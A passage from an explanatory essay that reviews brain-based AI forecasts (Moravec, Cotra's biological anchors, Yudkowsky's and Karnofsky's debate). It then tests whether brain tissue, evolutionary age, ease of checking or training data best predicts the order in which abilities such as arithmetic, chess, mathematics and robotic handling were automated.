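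Moravec's predictions about capability were less accurate. Several supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second in the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of them ran anything close to human-level AI. This is partly excusable, because Moravec had said in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, and that AI would have to wait for cheap computers. But cheap computers that are powerful enough by his estimate have existed for several years now, and no $1,000 machine can do everything a person can. AI did improve enormously in the 2020s, so his date was a reasonable guess for when major progress would start. He was wrong to expect that having a computer fast enough to run a human-level program would be sufficient to produce one.

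### Is AI limited by computing or by knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned this step as soon as the 1998 paper came out. Moravec had argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, using examples such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They worked instead on problems where progress seemed to be limited by how much knowledge people still had to encode. Moravec's examples couldn't show that faster computers would help with those problems.

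Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress would hold for acquiring those terabytes. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would matter if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power normally determined the rate of progress.

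Hanson also asked whose computing power determines the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec explored this with a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

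| Researchers | Computing per researcher, relative to a workstation | Year the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | about 2 | 19 |
| 125 | about 8 | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the researchers gains only six years, and Moravec doubted that the remaining ten could do enough trial and error in that time. He wrote that many discoveries depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became affordable, then hire millions of people.

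Both men were partly right. Language was one of the problems that seemed to depend on knowledge, and programs did need a vast amount of it. But large networks acquired it by training on text, so people didn't have to write it all down. That training takes far more computing than running the finished program. Moravec described this kind of training in 1998, but he left the computing it required out of his forecast.

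### From a brain-sized network to a training bill

Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, put training at the centre of her 2020 framework. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her main paths works like this, using middle values:

1. The brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra multiplied this by ten because current AI methods may be less efficient than the brain, which gives a network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
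2. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This assumes that it produces between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second, and that each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per output. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹ parameters.
3. The number of training examples grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. For this network it comes to about 10¹³.
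4. The network has to run for some time on each example before it finds out how well it did. Cotra called this time the horizon. At a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Her full calculation, which used ranges instead of single values, centred on 10³⁰.
5. At a horizon of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, training takes 10³³ FLOP.

The tenfold penalty in the first step was a judgement based on little data. Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural equivalents and found the inventions usually used energy 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently. Cotra also compared AI programs with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing, and thought DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar was about as sophisticated as a bee. But she thought the requirement was about tenfold lower because an AI system wouldn't need every skill that helped our ancestors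 survive.

The horizon is even less certain. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained that it depends on whether people can break hard tasks into easy ones. A network that has practised writing the next sentence may be able to write an essay by doing this repeatedly. If it can learn only from finished essays, each attempt costs far more. Cotra therefore used three ranges of horizon, from seconds to decades, and added three other ways to estimate training compute from biology. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gave these figures for the six:

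| Anchor | Biological quantity | Training compute, FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Genome | Information in human DNA | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

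She gave the last 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by about a billion seconds. Cotra gave it little weight because it implied that companies could already afford to train transformative AI, or nearly could. The genome anchor treats the 750 million bytes of human DNA as a parameter count, with each "example" lasting between one and 32 years because natural selection can act on an animal's genes only after the animal has lived for some time. Nobody knows how to train a network this way. Alexander also noted that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours.

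The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal. The last two figures are for tiny worms, which are so numerous that Cotra could ignore all other animals. The result is best understood as a very high upper bound, since engineers can surely improve on random mutation.

### What a hundredfold error does to the date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 10³³ FLOP of the medium-horizon path would have cost $10 quadrillion, many times the wealth of the world. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. If both halve every two and a half years, the total cost halves every 15 months. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that amount to double every two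 years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

On these assumptions, the falling bill meets the rising budget in about 2040, at around $170 billion.

If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the network needs 100 times as many parameters and about 40 times as many examples, so training takes about 4,000 times as much computing. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, training takes about 4,000 times less computing than at 10¹⁵.

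| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Training compute in 2020, FLOP | Year someone can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | about 2031 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10³³ | about 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁶ | about 2053 |

A hundredfold error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by roughly a decade. Raising the estimate delays the date by more than lowering it brings the date forward, because spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and after that only cheaper computing and better algorithms help. (The last row assumes US output of $21 trillion in 2020, growing by 3% a year.) Such errors matter even less in Moravec's forecast, where computing power doubles every year and so grows by a factor of 100 in less than seven years.

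Cotra combined all six anchors, with wide ranges for each, and estimated a 10% chance that someone could afford the training by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. The median is later than 2040 partly because the 2040 calculation uses a horizon near the bottom of the medium range.

Alexander tested the median by changing several assumptions at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the long horizon, cut maximum spending to 0.1% of national output, and assumed slower price declines and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of his changes pushed the date earlier and others pushed it later. He also noted that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their training estimates differed by many powers of ten.

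That agreement is weak evidence that any of the anchors is right, because when the amount of computing people can afford grows exponentially, very different targets turn into fairly similar dates. The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate, since an error in it compounds every year.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky argued that its arrival depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Moravec could forecast only the first. Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec's 1988 book predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when Moravec expected supercomputers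 to reach 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec's own summary of the book mentions only the later date for cheap machines.

Yudkowsky compared predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's computation to predicting it from the brain's power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AGI turns computation into intelligence.

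Yudkowsky did think the direction of the difference was predictable, and that a skilled designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person recognises in half a second has to take about 100 steps or fewer, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If he is right, the estimate based on the brain is too high, but it could still serve as an upper limit.

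He also objected to Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress as a steady reduction in the computing needed for training, which implies that old methods could match new ones with moderately more computing. He argued that, by her numbers, a program using the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing that DeepMind's AlphaGo used, which he thought was plainly false. He thought AGI would probably come from some new method, and that estimates for present-day networks might not apply to it at all.

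Karnofsky answered the electricity comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast in watts seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, and if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought AI's history showed this pattern for computation but not for electricity.

He also denied that the framework assumes AGI will come from present methods. It estimates when one expensive, brute-force method will become affordable. If a cheaper method turns up first, AGI will come sooner, so the estimate is a "soft upper bound". This answers much of the objection if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky also doubted that it would, and expected a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

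Karnofsky also judged Moravec more kindly. He found Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 impressive, because most people then would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If AGI arrives around 2030, that guess, made 22 to 32 years ahead, will have been 10 to 20 years too early.

Alexander sympathized with both sides. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. The scientist extends the growth in ship sizes and gets a date of 2052. The trend is real but has little to do with the problem. The analogy is imperfect, though, because more computing power can partly make up for not knowing how to build AI, while making a ship bigger doesn't help it reach space. With enough computing power, researchers could in principle search blindly through designs, as evolution did.

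He put most weight on the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to try them. Chess offers some evidence. Christiano reported that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But he said the 1995 software couldn't play at the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware. Better hardware therefore explains most of the fall in the cost of matching past achievements, but going beyond them may require new software, as Yudkowsky argued.

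### Passing a lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the first that AI developers have passed. Epoch AI estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP by the age of 30. The estimate multiplies a billion seconds by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which assumes that each synapse receives between 1 and 100 spikes per second. The energy evidence makes an average of 100 spikes per second very unlikely. At one spike per second, the total is 10²³ FLOP, about the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

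If training compute has since grown 3.6-fold a year, a recent rate that Alexander quotes, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it has grown sixfold a year, which is near the top of published estimates, they use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both totals are at least 20 times Epoch AI's highest figure for a human lifetime.

This shows that current methods can't match a person in every respect with a lifetime's worth of computation. AI systems also train on much more data than a person ever sees, so Epoch AI concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which supplied a baby's learning rules and instincts and may account for part of the brain's advantage.

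The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI, because a language model learns many things that no single person knows, and it can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them. Some of the extra computing goes toward these abilities. Even so, lifetime computation is a poor guide to how much computing training requires, because it measures only the human learning that happens after birth.

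### How forecasters use brain estimates now

By 2026, most forecasters thought Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared forecast and actual growth to find out why. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency had tripled each year. Longer training runs added to the difference. Overall, the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

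This error compounds each year. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, training compute would reach the medium-horizon figure of 10³³ in about 2038 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but around 2030 if it grew 10.7-fold. A later model based on Cotra's also gave 2030 when recalculated with the faster rate.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers. The computing needed to match one 2012 program fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a general system than a narrow one with a clear test. Later research found the reverse, since there was more room to improve on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

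Cotra's brain estimate mattered much less. Alexander reports that her forecast barely changes if it keeps only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days. He also thinks events have favoured Cotra over Yudkowsky on method, because AI has improved fairly predictably with computing power and nothing has replaced neural networks. Yudkowsky wrongly expected GPT-style networks to stop improving soon. But he was right that her dates were too late, and his warning that the rate of progress in knowledge was unknown describes her largest error quite well. None of this confirms the brain anchor, since the 2030 date is still only a forecast.

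*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats brain-based models as one method among several, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and the extrapolation of measured trends. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues value these models for making forecasters state their assumptions. But they point out that nobody has shown that an AI system with as much computing power as a brain will be generally intelligent, or systematically replicated the models. They also say that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the date by decades. That seems too strong for Cotra's model, where a 100-fold change moved the medium-horizon date by 9 to 13 years. It would be true if computing became cheaper much more slowly.

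The main alternative is to measure what AI can do and extend the trend. The evaluator METR records how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When Alexander wrote his 2026 review, the horizon was close to a full day. Sarma and colleagues write that, at the seven-month pace, AI systems could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s. More recent data suggest the trend may be speeding up, in which case such projects could be possible as early as late 2026 or early 2027.

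METR and Cotra use "horizon" differently. Cotra's is how long a network has to work during training before it gets useful feedback, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished system can do. METR's results still bear on Cotra's most uncertain number. Systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and they are unlikely to have each learned how by practising trillions of tasks that long. Learning to do long tasks apparently doesn't require equally long training examples, which counts against the most expensive of her brain-based paths.

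Extrapolating measured performance avoids guessing how much computing a brain does or how efficiently software could match it. But trends can break, and developers may train for the test. Cotra's brain estimate gave her model an endpoint, while forecasters who extrapolate from METR's results have to decide some other way how long a horizon is long enough. Alexander cites a guess by the forecasting group AI Futures that AI will start to improve itself in earnest at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months.

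## Whether brain size predicted the order in which abilities were automated

METR's results show how fast AI is improving at work people do on computers, but not which other abilities it will match next. A forecaster who relies on the amount of brain tissue an ability uses would expect software to match abilities that use less tissue earlier, because they should be easier to reproduce. Software has now matched enough abilities for a rough check of this prediction.

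### Nine abilities and their dates

The table lists nine abilities in the order software matched people. It is only an illustration, because most entries depend on a judgement about what to count. "Thought areas" are the half of the cortex that Van Essen assigned to thought, emotion and language, minus the language network. The fourth column assumes that walking and handling each use the entire cerebellum and that the other abilities use none of it.

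| Ability | Areas of cortex | Share of cortex | Share of all neurons, with cerebellum | Date matched | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Thought areas | 48% | 9% | 1950s | Multiplies ten-digit numbers |
| Chess | Thought areas | 48% | 9% | 1997 | Beats the world champion |
| Object recognition | Visual areas | 27% | 5% | About 2015 | Labels photographs as accurately as a person |
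| Speech transcription | Hearing areas, language network | 12% | 2% | 2016–17 | Makes as few errors as professionals on phone calls |
| Fluent language | Language network | 3.5% | 0.7% | About 2023 | Equals people on various written tasks |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | Thought areas | 48% | 9% | September 2026 | Needs fewer moves than the median person |
| Research mathematics | Thought areas | 48% | 9% | October 2026 | Proves a major conjecture that had defeated experts |
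| Walking | Movement and touch areas | 14% | 83% | Not yet | Copes with any ground a person can |
| Skilled handling | Movement, touch and visual areas | 41% | 88% | Not yet | Handles everyday objects as reliably as a person |

Some of the dates are open to argument. Microsoft announced in 2016 that its speech recognition system matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. IBM replied that careful transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured, and Microsoft's system reached that lower error rate in 2017. The automation of fluent language is harder to date. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) cites studies from 2021 to 2023 in which language models equalled or beat people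 at certain tasks.

The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must explore an unfamiliar game and work out its goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a language model, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The maps of the cortex don't divide the thought areas between arithmetic, chess, puzzles and mathematics, so all four are assigned the same share. That share probably overstates how much tissue each one uses. But if the four abilities use much the same tissue, its size can't explain why software matched people at arithmetic about 70 years before it matched them at research mathematics.

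We can compare the two orders by taking the abilities two at a time and counting how often the one with less tissue was automated first. Excluding ties, there are 29 pairs. With the cortex alone, the ability with less tissue came first in 11 of them, which is worse than guessing. Including the cerebellum raises the count to 20, and all nine additional pairs involve walking or handling.

This improvement depends on counting neurons. If we measure by mass instead, the cerebellum counts for much less, and ranking by tissue size gets 15 pairs right. The improvement also depends on assigning the cerebellum only to movement, although parts of it respond to language. Even 20 correct pairs out of 29 is weak evidence with so few abilities, since a random ranking would do at least that well more than one time in ten.

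Arithmetic may not need half the cortex. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec argued that clerical work is tiring mainly because of all the mental activity a clerk has to suppress, and that the part of the brain doing useful work is tiny. If arithmetic uses almost no tissue, the score rises to 19 of 32 pairs for the cortex alone and 26 of 32 with the cerebellum's neurons. (There are more pairs because arithmetic no longer ties with anything.) But one of the main reasons to think the useful part is tiny is that a simple machine can do arithmetic, so it would be circular to use that estimate to test whether tissue size predicts ease of automation.

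### Moravec's paradox

People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but programmers found the first task easier to automate than the second. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning has been comparatively easy to program, while perception and movement have been hard.

Moravec illustrated this in 1998 with a "landscape of human competence" that improving computers slowly flood, like rising water. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the mountain peaks. He wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had since reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

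Moravec's landscape fits the table fairly well. Arithmetic and chess were automated first, and walking and handling objects still haven't been fully automated. Moravec already knew about arithmetic and chess when he wrote, but he correctly predicted that movement would take longer to automate than theorem proving. He didn't place object recognition separately on the landscape. It seems to belong near the peaks, with the hardest abilities, because it is ancient and nearly everyone has it, yet software matched people at it before most of the other abilities.

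Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Written procedures such as bookkeeping are at most about 10,000 years old. They use social instincts that developed over several million years, and those instincts depend on perception and movement, which evolved over hundreds of millions. Zador and colleagues quote his 1988 remark that abstract thought "is a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". We notice the effort of abstract thought but not the older skills it depends on.

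This explanation is hard to reconcile with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which assumed that all brain tissue does about the same amount of computing for its size (*q* = 1). If evolution has had far longer to improve the tissue for seeing and moving, software may need more computing to replace a gram of that tissue than a gram of the tissue for thought. Scaling up from vision would then give too high an estimate for the whole brain, while scaling up from language would give too low an estimate for movement.

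Moravec also used the evolutionary order as a plan for building AI. He expected robot vacuum cleaners to lead to household robots with the brainpower of a lizard, then to robots comparable to mammals, primates and finally humans, with abstract reasoning added only in the last stage. He doubted that programs built for reasoning would ever acquire common sense. He was probably right about programs that follow hand-written rules. But networks trained on text became fluent and solved research problems while household robots still had trouble with dishes, so AI evidently doesn't have to start with lizard-like robots.

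### Epoch AI's explanation

Epoch AI accepts part of Moravec's explanation but argues that age alone isn't enough to make a skill hard to reproduce in software. According to the essay, age matters because natural selection works slowly. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. But being better at the skill must also help an animal survive or breed. Communication between animals is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. An animal gains little by communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so communication was under weak pressure to improve for most of its history.

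Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees evolved too recently to have improved as much. Plentiful training data can make up for the extra time evolution has had to improve an ability.

The argument depends on skills continuing to improve for as long as selection continues. If evolution found the best design for walking early on, the next hundred million years added nothing. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and takes AI's poor performance at some old skills as a sign that those skills had plenty of room to improve. This makes the reasoning partly circular when it is used to explain that same poor performance.

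The essay also suggests a way to estimate how much evolution has optimised a skill without knowing its history. Strong selection on a trait leaves people nearly equal in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as everyone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. A large gap between ordinary people and the best, after equal training, therefore suggests that a skill will be automated early. This would also explain why the paradox seems strange, since we judge how hard a skill is by how far the best people surpass us, and so think chess is hard and walking is easy.

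From these ideas Epoch AI predicted that AI would automate the following kinds of work, at least partly, before jobs that demand a lot of perception and dexterity:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that doesn't depend on physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

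The essay didn't predict an order within this list, but it did predict that car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. Working in person isn't an obstacle by itself, since teachers and pharmacists usually work in person and don't need unusual dexterity.

### Mathematics and robots in late 2026

The prediction about mathematics has held up very well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. A day after it was found, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Vellum, a company that publishes model comparisons, also reports that GPT-6 Astra produced two proofs about the gaps between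 prime numbers.

Software engineering also fits the prediction, since METR's time horizon is measured largely on software tasks and had reached about a day. Management is harder to judge, because Epoch AI expected people to keep management jobs for social and legal reasons even where AI could do much of the work.

Robots have improved quickly but are still well behind people. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models control a simulated humanoid. A model practises each of ten tasks five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, making 100 scored attempts in total.

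In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best of nine models, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. All nine got full marks for moving through a warehouse around packages, and Astra also got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If full marks meant succeeding every time, Astra succeeded in only 21 of its other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed five dishes in the rack in total.

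The AI company Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the body. Grasping caused much of the trouble. Every time a model managed to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. Walking caused less trouble, but a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

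A second test better shows how much of the difficulty comes from having a body. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, which sets 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, the best one completed five jobs. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary limits on its movement, none of the nine models completed any. So having a body makes the jobs harder, but the best model failed at most of them even without one. Models did much better on short, separate tasks with everything already in position, where the best model completed 46 of 80. Jobs with many steps are harder because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

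The strongest result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had picked and packed car parts with 96% success. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany.

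This is a useful job, but one attempt in 25 still failed. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The job is also much narrower than skilled handling in general. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the earlier version of the model, using a five-fingered hand, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed in a bulb only 36% of the time, and succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time. With simple two-fingered grippers, its success rates on other tasks ranged from 74% to 90%.

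Robots are closer to matching humans at walking. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the fastest and most agile robot bodies already far exceed human ability, and that the best robot hands are as dexterous as ours. But it is much easier to make a robot do something once than hundreds of times a day for years. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that walked well on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough, high-friction carpet, which led the company to buy many carpets.

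These results support Epoch AI's prediction that abstract work would be automated before dexterous work. They are only a modest test of its explanation, though, because chatbots were already fluent when the essay appeared, while robots could still do little. Anyone who expected that pattern to continue would have made the same prediction without considering evolution.

### Which predictor does best

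We can score other predictors on the same nine abilities by sorting them into three groups and counting only pairs from different groups.

The newest of these abilities in evolutionary terms are arithmetic, chess and research mathematics, which are cultural inventions. Speech, language and solving unfamiliar puzzles are older, and many animals share some form of recognizing objects, walking and handling objects.

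The abilities differ in how easily results can be checked. A computer can check arithmetic, chess, puzzles and formal proofs by itself. Checking photograph labels and transcripts requires a person's answers for comparison. People have to judge whether language is fluent, and testing walking and handling objects requires trials with a robot.

If the abilities are ranked by how easily training data could be found, arithmetic and chess come first because programmers could write those programs without much data. Next come the abilities that software could learn from photographs, recorded speech and text, which were plentiful. Solving unfamiliar puzzles, doing new mathematics, walking and handling objects come last because much less data was available for them.

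| Predictor | Expected to come first | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue size, cortex only | Least tissue | 11 of 29 |
| Tissue size with cerebellum, by mass | Least tissue | 15 of 29 |
| Tissue size with cerebellum, by neurons | Fewest neurons | 20 of 29 |
| Evolutionary age | Newest skills | 20 of 27 |
| Ease of checking | Easiest to check | 20 of 26 |
| Training data | Little needed, or plenty available | 26 of 26 |

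Training data predicts the order perfectly, but mostly because it is easy to sort abilities into the right groups when you already know the order in which they were automated. Mathematicians have published an enormous amount that a network can learn from, and a simulator can generate unlimited practice at walking. Moving either mathematics or walking to the middle group would make the prediction imperfect.

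The result also depends on when we say software matched mathematicians. In 1996 the program EQP took five weeks on a modest computer to prove the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. We use 2026 in the table because EQP searched for proofs in a narrow area and couldn't do general research. Using 1996 instead would make evolutionary age the best predictor, with 24 of 27 pairs in the right order, compared with 22 of 26 for training data.

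A few abilities help to separate the predictors. Object recognition is ancient and uses over a quarter of the cortex, yet software matched it early, when large collections of labelled photographs were available. That favours training data over age and tissue size. Language is much harder to check than a proof, but software became fluent before it could do research mathematics, which favours training data over ease of checking. Checking may speed up training, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, because programs that check proofs existed for decades before AI could find important new proofs.

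Walking and handling objects evolved long ago, have little recorded data, are slow to test, and use most of the brain's neurons if we count the cerebellum, so their late automation supports all four explanations about equally. A simpler cause is that researchers need robots to work on these skills. Hindustan Times describes a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, when anyone with a home computer could work on chess. An equivalent robot now costs around $50,000.

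Some of the remaining difficulty comes from how the model is connected to the robot. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is far too slow for most tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all 10 and typically took 4 minutes. The language model was the same in both cases, so neither the evolutionary age of the skill nor the brain tissue behind it can explain the improvement.

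None of the predictors can be used to estimate how much time passes between the automation of one ability and the next, and the gap between reasoning and handling objects may be short. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older system. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months. On tasks that need precision, the odds didn't measurably improve during that year but then rose 21-fold. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground expects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year. Handling would then be automated a year or two after research mathematics, and both some 70 years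 after arithmetic.
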